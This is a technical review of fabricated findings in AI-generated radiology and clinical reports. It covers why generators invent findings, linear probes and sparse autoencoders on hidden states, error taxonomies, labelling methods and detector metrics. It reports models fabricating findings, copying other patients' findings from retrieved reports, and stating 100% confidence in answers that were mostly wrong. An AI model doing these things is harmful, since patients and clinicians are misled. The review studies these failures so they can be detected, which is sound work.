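# Using internal features to detect fabricated findings in generated clinical reports

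## How report generators work and why they state findings that are not there

A report generator is an AI model that writes a clinical report from a medical image or a patient's record. Most recent ones are vision-language models, which process both images and text. Developers build them because demand for scans has outgrown the supply of radiologists, and a usable first draft would save time. The draft consists of findings, each of which is one clinical claim, such as "there is a small left pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung). A sentence may contain several findings. *ReXTrust* (Hardy, Kim and colleagues, 2024), for example, splits "No evidence of pneumonia, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" into three, one for each condition.

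Some findings in a draft report are fabricated, meaning that nothing in the image or record supports them. Findings with support are called grounded. Papers more often use the term "hallucination", which is looser and sometimes includes omissions, where the report leaves out a finding that the scan shows. Fabricated findings are usually fluent and plausible, so someone has to check the scan to catch them. Researchers have therefore asked whether a generator's internal activity differs when it fabricates, and whether a small classifier could detect the difference and flag the statement.

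### From X-ray to report

Most current generators consist of an image encoder, a converter and a language model. MAIRA-2, a chest X-ray model from Microsoft, is a convenient example because its weights are public and *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) gives its dimensions in full.

The image encoder is a neural network with 87 million parameters. It divides an X-ray of 518 by 518 pixels into a 37-by-37 grid of 1,369 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. For each patch, it produces a list of numbers describing what the patch contains. A small four-layer network, called the adapter, then converts each list into the format that the language model uses for text. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model receives the X-ray as a sequence of 1,369 image tokens.

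The language model has about 7 billion parameters. Microsoft's team started from Vicuna, an open general-purpose model, and trained it together with the adapter on 510,848 examples from 226,077 patients. Besides the current frontal X-ray, the input can include a side view, an earlier X-ray with its report, and short text fields such as the reason for the examination. Only 26.5% of the training examples came with an earlier study. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same model, reports an average of 3,358 tokens per case, most of them image tokens.

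The model then writes the report one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the text and starts again. Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *CWCD*, write the probability of a whole report as a product over these steps:

P(r | v, u) = ∏ₜ P(rₜ | v, u, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Here v stands for the image tokens, u for the prompt text and rₜ for the report's t-th token. The terms r₁ to rₜ₋₁ are the model's own earlier output, which becomes part of its input at every later step, alongside the image. The formula does not require the image to have more influence than this earlier text. A findings section can run past 200 tokens, so the input can contain a lot of the model's own text towards the end.

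### Hidden states and how to read them

At each layer, the language model represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. MAIRA-2's language model has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

A layer changes the hidden state in two steps. First, an operation called attention gathers information from earlier positions in the sequence and adds a vector (another list of 4,096 numbers) to the state. Then a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time, adds a second vector. Researchers call the running sum from the first layer to the last the residual stream. The model turns the final sum into probabilities for the next token.

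When the model is about to name a disease, attention also has to bring evidence from the image positions to the current position. The same operation brings in information from the sentences already written, and both end up in the same 4,096 numbers.

An average MAIRA-2 case produces some 440 million of these numbers across all tokens and layers, far too many for anyone to inspect. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a single property from them, in this case fabrication. The simplest version is linear. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, define it for a token i with hidden state hᵢ at one chosen layer:

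p(token i belongs to a fabricated passage) = σ(wᵀhᵢ + b)

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight from the list w, sums the results and adds a constant b. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the total into a probability. For MAIRA-2, the probe has 4,097 learned numbers per layer, compared with 7 billion in the language model, which remains unchanged. Training requires labelled examples, in which people or another model have marked the unsupported tokens. An algorithm then adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. If a linear probe succeeds, the hidden state contains the information in a simple form, but the generator does not necessarily use it.

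A probe can read the model's internal states before the model starts writing or at the tokens of the report. *HALP* (2026) takes its readings before the model has written anything, from the encoder's output, the language model's states at the image tokens and its state at the end of the question. These readings can give an early warning about a whole answer, but they cannot identify a particular false sentence. That requires running the probe on the report's tokens, which can be done after the report is finished, because feeding it back through the model reconstructs the same hidden states. Choosing which tokens to probe is complicated because, according to CH-Wang and colleagues, the signal may appear before the false word or only afterwards, once the model has processed what it wrote.

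A probe can detect only what its labels define, while a sparse autoencoder is more exploratory. It is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that single entries, called dictionary features, correspond to concepts people can name, such as a pacemaker or an enlarged heart. The dictionary that Bouzid and colleagues built for MAIRA-2 has 16,384 entries, of which an average of 256 are active per token. Each entry has its own vector, which researchers can use to steer the generator. They add a multiple of the vector to the hidden states during generation to push the text towards the concept, or subtract it to push the text away. Bouzid and colleagues suggest, as one use, stopping a generator from describing conversations with the referring physician, since it cannot know whether they took place.

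Hardy and colleagues sort detectors by how much access to the model they need. White-box methods, which include every probe, use hidden states and therefore require the model's weights. Gray-box methods use only the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens, on the theory that a model spreads probability across more alternatives when it fabricates. Black-box methods use only the output text, for instance by generating the report several times and checking which findings recur, or by having a separate model compare the text with the scan. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes CLEAR, a black-box detector that disturbs the part of the image a phrase seems to refer to, runs the generator again, and measures how the text and the match between phrase and image change. A hospital that buys a closed product will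 often be limited to black-box methods, unless the vendor runs a probe for it.

### Why a generator fabricates

Training rewards a report generator for predicting the next token in reports written by radiologists. Using the image accurately improves these predictions, but so does learning the usual wording of reports, which is much easier than learning to detect a faint shadow in a large scan.

The effect is clearest in three-dimensional CT, where training data are scarcer and most findings are absent from most scans. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined four published CT report generators and found that they relied on a small set of generic reports. One of them, CT-CHAT, detected about 21% of the most common abnormalities and 3.5% of the rarest. Its wording still matched the radiologists' reports more closely than that of the paper's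 own system, which found far more disease. Many of the errors in CT are omissions, though these generators also over-reported common findings.

Srivastava and colleagues ran LLaVA-Rad, another chest X-ray report generator, on 100 randomly chosen images and measured how much attention went to the image tokens at every step. It fell steadily as the report grew, while attention to the text rose. They hypothesize that this shift explains many fabrications, because the text already written makes findings that often occur together likely to appear together in the report. For example, an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs often occur together because heart failure causes both. Once "cardiomegaly" (enlarged heart) is in the draft, "edema" (fluid) becomes a likely continuation whether or not the image shows any. The measured decline in attention is solid enough, but attention weights are an imperfect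 guide to what determines an output.

Some fabrications occur because the radiologists who wrote the training reports had information that the model lacks. Their reports often contain phrases such as "unchanged" or "new from prior exam", which compare the scan with an earlier one. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) describes how models trained on these reports without the earlier scans reproduce such phrases, even for patients who have no earlier scans. Better image analysis would not prevent these errors, because the input does not include the evidence needed for a comparison.

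Removing the image is the most direct way to test how much of a report a generator can produce from language habits alone. In *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision–Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) replaced 2,347 X-rays with blank images and scored the resulting reports against the radiologists' originals. Their own generator, CheXLoc, depended on the image more than any other they tested. Its score fell by 0.434 from 1.226, which leaves about 0.79 for the blank-image reports, higher than the 0.694 that MAIRA-2 reached with the real X-rays. In their printed example, MedVersa (a general medical imaging model) and four other systems described abnormalities in the blank image. MAIRA-2 produced a normal report, which they consider reasonable. A normal report is less alarming, but a blank image no more supports a finding of clear lungs than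 it supports a finding of a tumor. When they erased only the region of a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) from an X-ray, MAIRA-2 still reported the pneumothorax, though this single case is weak evidence of how often that happens.

General-purpose models behave similarly. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked the leading models of late 2025 about images without attaching any, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each, diseases together made up the larger share of its answers, whereas CT generators lean towards normal reports. The direction in which a model leans evidently depends on the training text and the question, so no single correction will suit every generator.

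### Whether fabrication leaves an internal trace

A report generator can write "effusion" because attention brought in evidence from the lower corner of the lung, or because the preceding sentence made the word likely. The output is the same in both cases, but different information flowed into the residual stream, so the hidden states may well differ.

Some evidence supports this. Running the hidden state at an image token through the model's output stage, as if the model were about to write a word there, produces a list of words that the model associates with that patch of the image. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) reports, from earlier work on general images such as everyday photographs, that these lists help to separate objects that are in the picture from objects that the model made up. Words with real support also stay near the top of the ranking at the step where the model writes an unsupported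 one. In such cases the model has the evidence but the text does not reflect it, which is close to the best case for a detector.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tested whether a model's internal activations show if its answer depends on the image, using radiology questions among others. They asked models the same question with and without the image. If both answers agreed and used nearly the same words, they labeled the answer as independent of the image. If the model declined to answer without the image, they labeled it as dependent. They then collected pairs of lightly reworded questions about one image that had received opposite labels, so that a probe could not succeed by recognizing the topic. On the radiology questions, linear probes on the residual stream classified 75% of answers correctly in a small model and 72% in a larger one, where guessing would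 give 50%. Probes that compared the two members of a pair reached 97% and 96%. The lower figures are the relevant ones for clinical use because a real report has no matched partner.

Whether a generator used the image to produce a finding is also separate from whether the finding is true. A generator can write "no pneumothorax" by default and be right, because most patients do not have one. It can also use the image and misread it. A probe that detects findings written without using the image would flag the correct default and miss the misreading.

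The main reason for doubt comes from work on text-only models. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided false answers to factual questions into two groups. Some had little connection to the subject of the question, such as a random birthplace for an obscure person. Others came from a strong but wrong association, such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because he has many ties to the city. Existing detectors separated the unconnected errors from correct answers well, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing, but scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on the errors of association. The model's hidden states are similar whether it recalls a wrong association or a right one. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mostly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge, and only incidentally whether the answer is true.

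If that carries over to radiology, the fabrications that Srivastava and colleagues describe would be hard to detect, since "edema" after "cardiomegaly" is an error of association. It may not carry over completely, because Cheang and colleagues used short questions with no source to consult, whereas a report generator has the scan in its input, and a conflict between scan and text could be detectable in its hidden states. But that conflict can also disappear. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that earlier text can alter the model's internal representation of the picture, so that after writing "knife" it represents a fork that is not there. They support this with a probe of the vision-language model LLaVA. Ben-Levi and colleagues likewise suspect that some of their image-independent answers rest on false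 visual content inside the model and others on text habits alone, although they have not yet tested the distinction causally. When a model represents false visual content, its hidden states, probabilities and text all agree, so a probe may have nothing to detect.

Probes should therefore do best on statements with no basis in the input and worst on plausible misreadings. CH-Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in news summaries, where unsupported additions were easier to detect at every layer than statements that contradicted the article. Their probes also transferred poorly from one writing task to another, and they acknowledge that there may be no consistent signal of fabrication, only signals specific to each task.

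Gray-box and black-box methods that look for uncertainty will miss fabrications that show none. *HACK* (2025) examined false answers to questions that a model could otherwise answer correctly, and found that 9% to 43% of them came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure. Zou and colleagues point out that fabricated phrases can also stay the same across repeated generations.

### Measuring a detector

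A detector gives each finding a score, and its users choose a threshold above which a finding gets a flag. Suppose that a set of reports contains 1,000 findings, of which 200 are fabricated, and that a detector produces these (invented) counts:

| | Fabricated | Grounded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of fabricated findings that the detector flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 160 of 240, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of grounded findings that the detector flags, here 80 of 800, or 10%. Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false positive rate but cannot lower either.

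AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds at once. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fabricated finding scores higher than a randomly chosen grounded one, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.0. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves.)

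AUROC is useful for comparing detectors across datasets because it does not depend on how common fabrication is, but precision depends on it heavily. If only 50 of the 1,000 findings were fabricated, the same detector at the same threshold would flag 40 of them along with 95 grounded findings. Its AUROC, recall and false positive rate would not change, but its precision would fall to 30%, so about seven in ten flags would be false alarms.

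## Which errors a detector should look for

Counting fabricated findings requires first deciding which errors to count. A draft report can contain an invented disease, place a real one in the wrong lung, describe a large effusion as small, or omit a finding. Researchers wrote most existing lists of these errors to score whole reports, so a detector that examines one statement at a time can use only part of each list.

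### The six categories used in radiology

*Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023) provides a widely used list of six error categories. Six board-certified radiologists compared 200 pairs of chest X-ray reports. Each pair contained a reference report, which a clinician had written about the X-ray, and a candidate report. The radiologists counted the candidate's errors in each category, counting clinically significant and insignificant errors separately.

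| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | The candidate contains a finding that is not in the reference | An effusion that the reference does not mention |
| Missing finding | The reference contains a finding that is not in the candidate | No mention of scarring in the upper lung |
| Wrong location | The finding is real but in another place | Right upper lobe instead of right lower lobe |
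| Wrong severity | The finding is real but larger or smaller | "Small" effusion instead of "large" |
| False comparison | The candidate compares with an earlier scan and the reference does not | "Unchanged from prior" |
| Missing comparison | The reference describes a change since an earlier scan and the candidate does not | No mention that an effusion has grown |

ReXVal cannot show how often report generators make each kind of error, because no generator wrote its candidate reports. For each reference report, Yu and colleagues chose the most similar reports from the training set of MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and their reports. The radiologists compared these candidates with the reference reports, not with the X-rays. A false finding in ReXVal is therefore one that the reference report doesn't mention. Such a finding is usually, but not always, absent from the X-ray.

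In *GREEN*, Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to count errors in the same six categories, and the GREEN score is now a common measure of report quality. *ReEvalMed* (2025) lists three more automatic metrics based on ReXVal's categories. The boundaries between categories are looser than they look in the table. In a sample output from GREEN, a mention of a discussion between doctors is listed under false comparisons, presumably because no other category fits. Radiologists also disagree about the counts. Ostmeier and colleagues found that pairs of ReXVal radiologists differed by an average of 0.83 significant errors per report.

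*ReXErr-v1* has 12 categories of error, including language errors, because its makers used them to insert realistic mistakes into correct reports. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026) uses only four of the six GREEN categories. The other two cover comparisons with earlier scans, and the researchers had removed references to those scans from their data.

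### Grading errors by urgency

Dividing errors into significant and insignificant puts an invented pneumothorax in the same group as an invented nodule, although the pneumothorax could send a patient into an emergency procedure. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, use four tiers instead and give each a weight:

| Tier | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1.0 | Tension pneumothorax (trapped air under pressure around the lung) |
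| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | Nodule, moderate pleural effusion, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | Extra rib at the base of the neck, correctly placed device |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Wear in the spine, winding aorta |

The tier depends on the patient as well as the finding. Calcium in the wall of the aorta is expected at age 75 but may need follow-up at 25. Baharoon and colleagues also divide errors about real findings into eight kinds, including location, severity, measurement, certainty and comparison with earlier scans, and set rules for which ones matter. They treat naming the wrong lung as significant but naming the wrong part of the correct lobe as negligible. For a nodule under 6 mm, a measurement error counts only if it exceeds 2 mm.

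The weights bring automatic scores somewhat closer to radiologists' judgment, though the sample is small. On four sets of 50 ReXVal reports, the rank correlation between CRIMSON's error count and the radiologists' count of significant errors was 0.72 to 0.74 without the weights and 0.77 to 0.80 with them. The tier assignments are also uncertain. GPT-5.2, the language model that does the grading, chose the same tier as a radiologist for 75% to 82% of errors, depending on the radiologist. Most disagreements were between neighboring tiers.

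The report score CRIMSON ignores normal findings, but a detector has to score "There is no pneumothorax" like any other statement, and that statement is dangerous if it is wrong. Hardy and colleagues therefore give a denied finding the grade it would have if it were present, so "no pneumothorax" goes in the emergency tier. They had GPT-4o assign the grades and asked a clinician to check 60 of them. The clinician moved 8 of the 30 lower-tier findings up into the clinically important tiers and moved none down. A detector that skipped everything GPT-4o graded as unimportant would have skipped some findings that the clinician considered important.

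### How often models make each error: HalluCXR

Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, measured errors in the output of actual models. They gave six models 856 chest X-rays from 220 MIMIC-CXR patients and made three requests about each X-ray, for a total of 15,408 outputs: describe all findings, answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and provide a differential diagnosis (a list of possible explanations). They sorted the errors into eight categories and gave each category a range on a severity scale from 1 (minor) to 3 (clinically dangerous).

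| Category | Meaning | Severity | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Finding that is not in the reference data | 1–3 | 22,560 |
| Omission | Finding in the reference data left out | 1–3 | 13,542 |
| Reasoning error | Incorrect clinical inference | 2–3 | 2,921 |
| Severity distortion | Severity overstated or understated | 1–2 | 1,888 |
| Detail fabrication | Invented specifics | 1–3 | 1,311 |
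| Spatial error | Wrong side or location | 2–3 | 1,299 |
| Template overfitting | Generic text that ignores the case | 1–2 | 1,218 |
| Self-contradiction | Conflicting statements | 1–2 | 149 |

Wang and Li found the errors in two ways. A keyword program searched every output for 12 kinds of abnormality, accounted for negations such as "no evidence of", and compared the result with labels that other software had extracted from the radiologists' reports. It could detect only fabrications and omissions. A language model, Gemini, then checked the outputs of five of the six models for all eight categories of error. The counts for the sixth model, GPT-5.1, cover only fabrications and omissions, so the table understates the other six categories.

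The human check supports the keyword program much better than the judge. Two co-authors with training in clinical informatics annotated 250 outputs. Against their annotations, the keyword program had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.959, and the judge had 0.907. But the judge found errors in 34 of the 38 outputs that the annotators considered free of errors. Wang and Li attribute its poor chance-corrected agreement to the small number of clean outputs. That is part of the explanation, but a judge that flags nearly everything is of little use for estimating how often errors occur, so the percentages below come from the keyword program.

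| Model | Normal X-rays | Requests to describe all findings | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 7.6% | 79.1% | 61.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 69.3% | 81.7% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 86.9% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 95.7% | 71.2% |
| InternVL2 | 70.8% | 97.2% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 43.4% | 83.2% | 82.3% |

Each figure is the share of outputs with at least one error, and the last two columns include omissions. The first column is the most relevant to fabrication because a normal X-ray has no abnormality to omit. All five models that write free text fabricated findings in 43% to 89% of their outputs on normal X-rays. BiomedCLIP's rate is low because it matches the image against a fixed list of findings instead of writing text. The other models' rates are probably higher than they would be in routine reporting, since a request for a differential diagnosis encourages speculation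 even when there is nothing to diagnose.

Wang and Li also conclude that errors are most severe on normal X-rays, where 51.9% received the top severity grade, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% on abnormal ones. This result is less secure because it depends on the judge, and because their own example of a top-grade error is a pneumothorax fabricated on a normal image, so the scale itself is biased toward this result.

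The models over-reported common findings and missed rare ones. They most often fabricated lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%), and most often missed a widened central chest (79.8%), fractures (75.0%) and pneumothorax (71.2%). This fits the previous section's account, in which a generator falls back on what reports usually contain. However, the rates for rare findings are based on few cases, only 18 for fractures. *CogRad* (2026), which describes a report generator made of several cooperating agents, also lists effusion and lung opacity among the findings its system fabricated most. It lists pneumothorax too, so generators do not always under-report rare findings.

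Longer outputs contained errors more often. Outputs with errors averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for those without. Length alone detected errors with an AUROC of 0.782 across all models and up to 0.908 for a single model. Much of this performance comes from mixing the three requests, since yes-or-no answers are short and easier to get right. When the request was to describe all findings, the task closest to report writing, the AUROC fell to 0.645.

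Longer reports are bound to contain errors more often because they contain more findings. If every finding had an independent 5% chance of being fabricated, 23% of reports with five findings would contain at least one fabrication, compared with 64% of reports with 20 findings. Length cannot show which finding is wrong, but it is a useful baseline because a probe that scores whole reports may be measuring little more than their length. Models' own statements of confidence were misleading in at least one case. Qwen2-VL gave 100% confidence for 89% of its answers, and 73.6% of those answers contained errors.

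### Results on newer models

HalluCXR's models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models still fabricate findings, but their tests use different images and definitions, so the results cannot show how much models have improved. *RESPClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of respiratory specialist care, reports fabricated imaging findings in 437 of 1,372 responses (32%), with rates ranging from 21% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 39% for GPT-5.4 Mini. In *Trick-or-Treat* (2026), three leading models of late 2026 described clinical photographs that mostly showed normal anatomy or harmless variations. GPT-6 Astra reported nonexistent abnormalities in 37.5% of the photographs, Gemini 4 Argon in 35% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 25%. These rates are based on only 40 photographs per model, none of them X-rays.

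A model's error rates also vary between hospitals. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) compares two medical models, CheXagent and MedGemma, on three collections of X-rays. CheXagent's false positive rate for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) was 56 percentage points higher on MIMIC-CXR than on OpenI. MedGemma reported no abnormalities in 21,862 judgments on PadChest. A detector trained at one hospital may therefore have to catch a very different mix of errors at another.

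### Written notes and summaries

Error rates are much lower when a model works from text. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, using 18 experimental set-ups with 25 transcripts each. Two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something that the transcript did not support. Asgari and colleagues divide these into four types:

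- Fabrication (43%): information that does not appear in the transcript.
- Negation (30%): a denial of something clinically relevant, such as "no allergies" after the patient described one.
- Contextual error (17%): a mixture of unrelated topics.
- Causality (10%): a cause that nobody in the consultation gave for a condition.

They sort omissions by whether the missing information concerns the current problem, the patient's background (earlier illnesses, medication, family and social circumstances), or the explanation and plan. They count an error of either kind as major if it could change diagnosis or treatment, and grade the possible harm from major errors on a five-step scale from minor to catastrophic.

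Unsupported sentences were more often major than omissions were (44% compared with 16.7%), and Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. This is true of each error, but omissions accounted for more major errors in total. The doctors found 1,712 omissions, of which 286 were major, and only 84 major hallucinations. That is roughly two major omissions in every three notes and one major hallucination in every five, so a perfect detector of unsupported statements would have left most of the major errors in place.

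The study covers one model, now old, and all of its authors worked for Tortus AI, which makes software for writing clinical notes. Its low rate is still plausible for text-to-text work. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) tested a language model that reorganized existing radiology reports, and medical residents found unsupported content in 5 of 513 X-ray reports and 6 of 407 CT reports. Other studies report far more errors. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies with rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the 30 analyzed the risk to patients. Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues have since developed a framework for doing so in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (2026). It applies failure mode, effects and criticality analysis to generated clinical text. This engineering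 method lists the ways a process can fail and ranks them by their consequences.

### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to remove false comparisons by editing hidden states. They define the error as referring to an earlier examination, with phrases such as "no interval change" or "worsening opacity", when the model has received only the current one. Generators pick up such phrases from their training reports, and more than 76% of the MIMIC-CXR training reports mention an earlier examination.

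This definition differs from ReXVal's, under which radiologists looked for comparisons that were missing from the reference report. Suppose a generator receives one X-ray and writes "unchanged", and the radiologist who wrote the reference report had the earlier scan and also wrote "unchanged". The statement is correct under ReXVal's rule, but Li and colleagues would class it as a fabrication that happened to be right, since nothing in the input could have supported it. A probe trained on ReXVal-style labels would therefore learn to treat some unsupported comparisons as correct.

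Researchers also disagree about how serious these errors are. In *ReFiSco*, Tian, Hartung and colleagues (2023) told radiologists to count any generated comparison as "not actionable", the mildest of their four grades of error. Li and colleagues make a more convincing argument for reports that will guide care. They point out that a false "stable" can delay treatment and a false "worsening" can lead to unnecessary procedures.

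When the generator received no earlier scan, a probe is hardly needed to catch false comparisons. A program would find most of them by searching for words such as "unchanged" and checking whether the input included an earlier study. A probe is more useful when the generator did receive an earlier scan, because the comparison could then be right or wrong.

### Findings copied from other patients

Some systems use a technique called retrieval, in which they search a database for similar X-rays and add the reports on them to the generator's prompt. These reports give a general-purpose model examples of how radiologists describe such images, but they also include other patients' findings.

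Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, measured how often a model copies findings from other patients' reports into the one it is writing. They ran LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose vision-language model, on 100 MIMIC-CXR studies under three conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the reports on the three most similar X-rays from other patients, and with three deliberately mismatched reports. They counted a finding as copied if it appeared in the generated report and in a retrieved report but not in the reference report. At least one copied finding appeared in 76% of the reports written with similar cases and 98% of those written with mismatched ones.

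Three full reports mention many conditions, so a finding that the model invented could match one of them by coincidence. To measure this, Idoko and colleagues compared the reports written from the X-ray alone with the retrieved reports that the model had not seen. An unsupported finding still matched in 18% of the studies, so coincidence explains less than a quarter of the 76%.

The wording is even stronger evidence of copying. When the prompt included similar cases, 95% of the generated reports contained at least eight consecutive words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the reference, compared with none without retrieval. The copied passages included "right breast is absent" and a thyroid goiter "as seen on prior CT", both of which described other patients.

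The search causes much of the problem. It matches X-rays mainly by anatomy and by how they were taken, and disease has little effect on the match. For 24 of 28 normal X-rays, it returned at least one abnormal report. A higher similarity score did not make copying less likely. Retrieval also doubled the model's score for identifying the right conditions, from 0.201 to 0.402. The study is a pilot, and its 100 X-rays came from only 27 patients. Its model was not trained for radiology, so a specialized generator may copy less.

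A probe could have difficulty detecting copied findings. A model that copies "right breast is absent" has a clear source for the phrase in its input, so its hidden states may resemble those of a model describing the patient correctly. This is conjecture, since Idoko and colleagues did not test any detectors. A simple text comparison between the draft and the retrieved reports would catch word-for-word copies even if a probe missed them.

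### One report, statement by statement

Suppose that a patient has a chest X-ray after a fall. There is no earlier scan. The X-ray shows a broken rib, a pneumothorax and a large pleural effusion, all on the left, a nodule in the right upper lobe, and a heart of normal size. A generator with retrieval writes this (invented) report:

"There is a small left pleural effusion. There is consolidation in the right lower lobe, unchanged from the prior study. There is a nodule in the left upper lobe. A right-sided central line is in place. There is no pneumothorax. The heart size is normal."

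| Statement | X-ray or record | Category | Can a detector score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small left effusion | Large left effusion | Wrong severity | Yes |
| Consolidation in the right lower lobe | None | False finding | Yes |
| Unchanged from the prior study | No prior study | False comparison | Yes |
| Nodule in the left upper lobe | Nodule in the right upper lobe | Wrong location | Yes |
| Central line in place | None; copied from a retrieved report | False finding | Yes |
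| No pneumothorax | Left pneumothorax | Missing finding, explicitly denied | Yes |
| Heart size normal | Normal | Grounded | Yes |
| (Nothing written) | Broken left rib | Missing finding | No |

The second sentence contains two findings, which need separate scores because either could be true without the other. The statement with the wrong severity and the one with the wrong location are both partly right, so whether a detector flags them depends on its training labels.

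ReXVal's list counts both the pneumothorax and the rib as missing findings, but a detector could detect only the pneumothorax error. The generator wrote "There is no pneumothorax", so the detector has tokens to examine. This is probably the most urgent error in the report. The generator wrote nothing about the rib, so there are no hidden states for a probe to score and no token probabilities for a gray-box detector.

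When the usual measures (AUROC, recall and precision) are computed over written findings, they stay the same however many findings the generator leaves out, and a generator could improve its record by writing fewer findings.

Filtering reports to remove fabrications can make omissions worse. Wang and Li combined the six models by vote. Accepting any finding that at least one model reported gave a fabrication rate of 32.9% and an omission rate of 12.4%. Requiring three votes lowered fabrication to 5.4% but raised omission to 53.0%. Deleting every statement that a probe flags would carry the same risk, since some flags would be wrong, and it could not add findings the report had missed, such as the broken rib.

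To find omissions, a detector has to start from the image instead. A separate classifier could list the abnormalities on the X-ray and compare the list with the draft. A probe on the generator's image tokens might do the same, but only if the generator represents the fracture internally.

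## Labelling generated statements as grounded or fabricated

A probe needs a large set of labelled findings for training, and more for testing. Ideally, radiologists would check every finding against the scan, but few research teams can get that much of their time. Most teams use software to compare the generated text with the reference report. A "fabricated" label then means that the reference report does not support the finding, though the scan might.

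Most of the comparison methods were designed to score whole reports, but training a probe requires a label for every finding. A method can therefore rank reports well and still be of little use for training a probe.

### Asking a language model about each finding

Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024), in *RadFlag*, developed a labelling method that Hardy and colleagues later used to train their probe, ReXTrust. It has three steps:

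1. Split the generated report into statements. Zhang and colleagues used sentences, and Hardy and colleagues used single findings.
2. Give a language model the statement and the reference report, and ask whether the report entails the statement, meaning that the statement must be true if the report is. The model answers "completely entailed", "partially entailed" or "not entailed".
3. Turn the answer into a label. Both teams treat complete entailment as grounded and the other two answers as fabricated.

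The prompt contains rules for choosing an answer. For example, a reference report that mentions "bilateral atelectasis" completely entails "atelectasis in the left lung", while one that describes moderate cardiomegaly only partially entails "mild cardiomegaly". If the report does not mention an abnormality, the answer is "not entailed", because radiologists normally list the abnormalities they see. But a report that does not mention bones completely entails "there are no bony abnormalities", because radiologists often leave normal findings out.

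These defaults are reasonable, but they tie the label to the wording. When the reference report doesn't mention an abnormality, a statement that it is present counts as fabricated and a statement that it is absent counts as grounded. A probe could therefore get many labels right just by detecting whether a statement is positive or negative.

Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels against those of a radiologist, a medical resident and another clinician, who labelled 547 sentences:

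| | Clinician: grounded | Clinician: fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: grounded | 279 | 47 |
| GPT-4: fabricated | 42 | 179 |

GPT-4 and the clinicians agreed on 84% of the sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.66 for this table. GPT-4 missed 21% of the sentences that the clinicians considered unsupported, and 19% of its "fabricated" labels were wrong. Like GPT-4, the clinicians compared the sentences with reference reports, so these figures do not include errors in the reference reports. Hardy and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4o, but relied on this earlier check instead of repeating it.

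### RadFact: two directions and a location

Bannur and colleagues developed RadFact to evaluate MAIRA-2. It uses the language model Llama 3 to check whether the reference report entails each generated sentence, and then whether the generated report entails each reference sentence. The share of generated sentences that pass is called logical precision, and the share of reference sentences that pass is called logical recall. Fabricated findings lower precision and omissions lower recall. Only the first check produces labels for a probe, because the second tests sentences the radiologist wrote.

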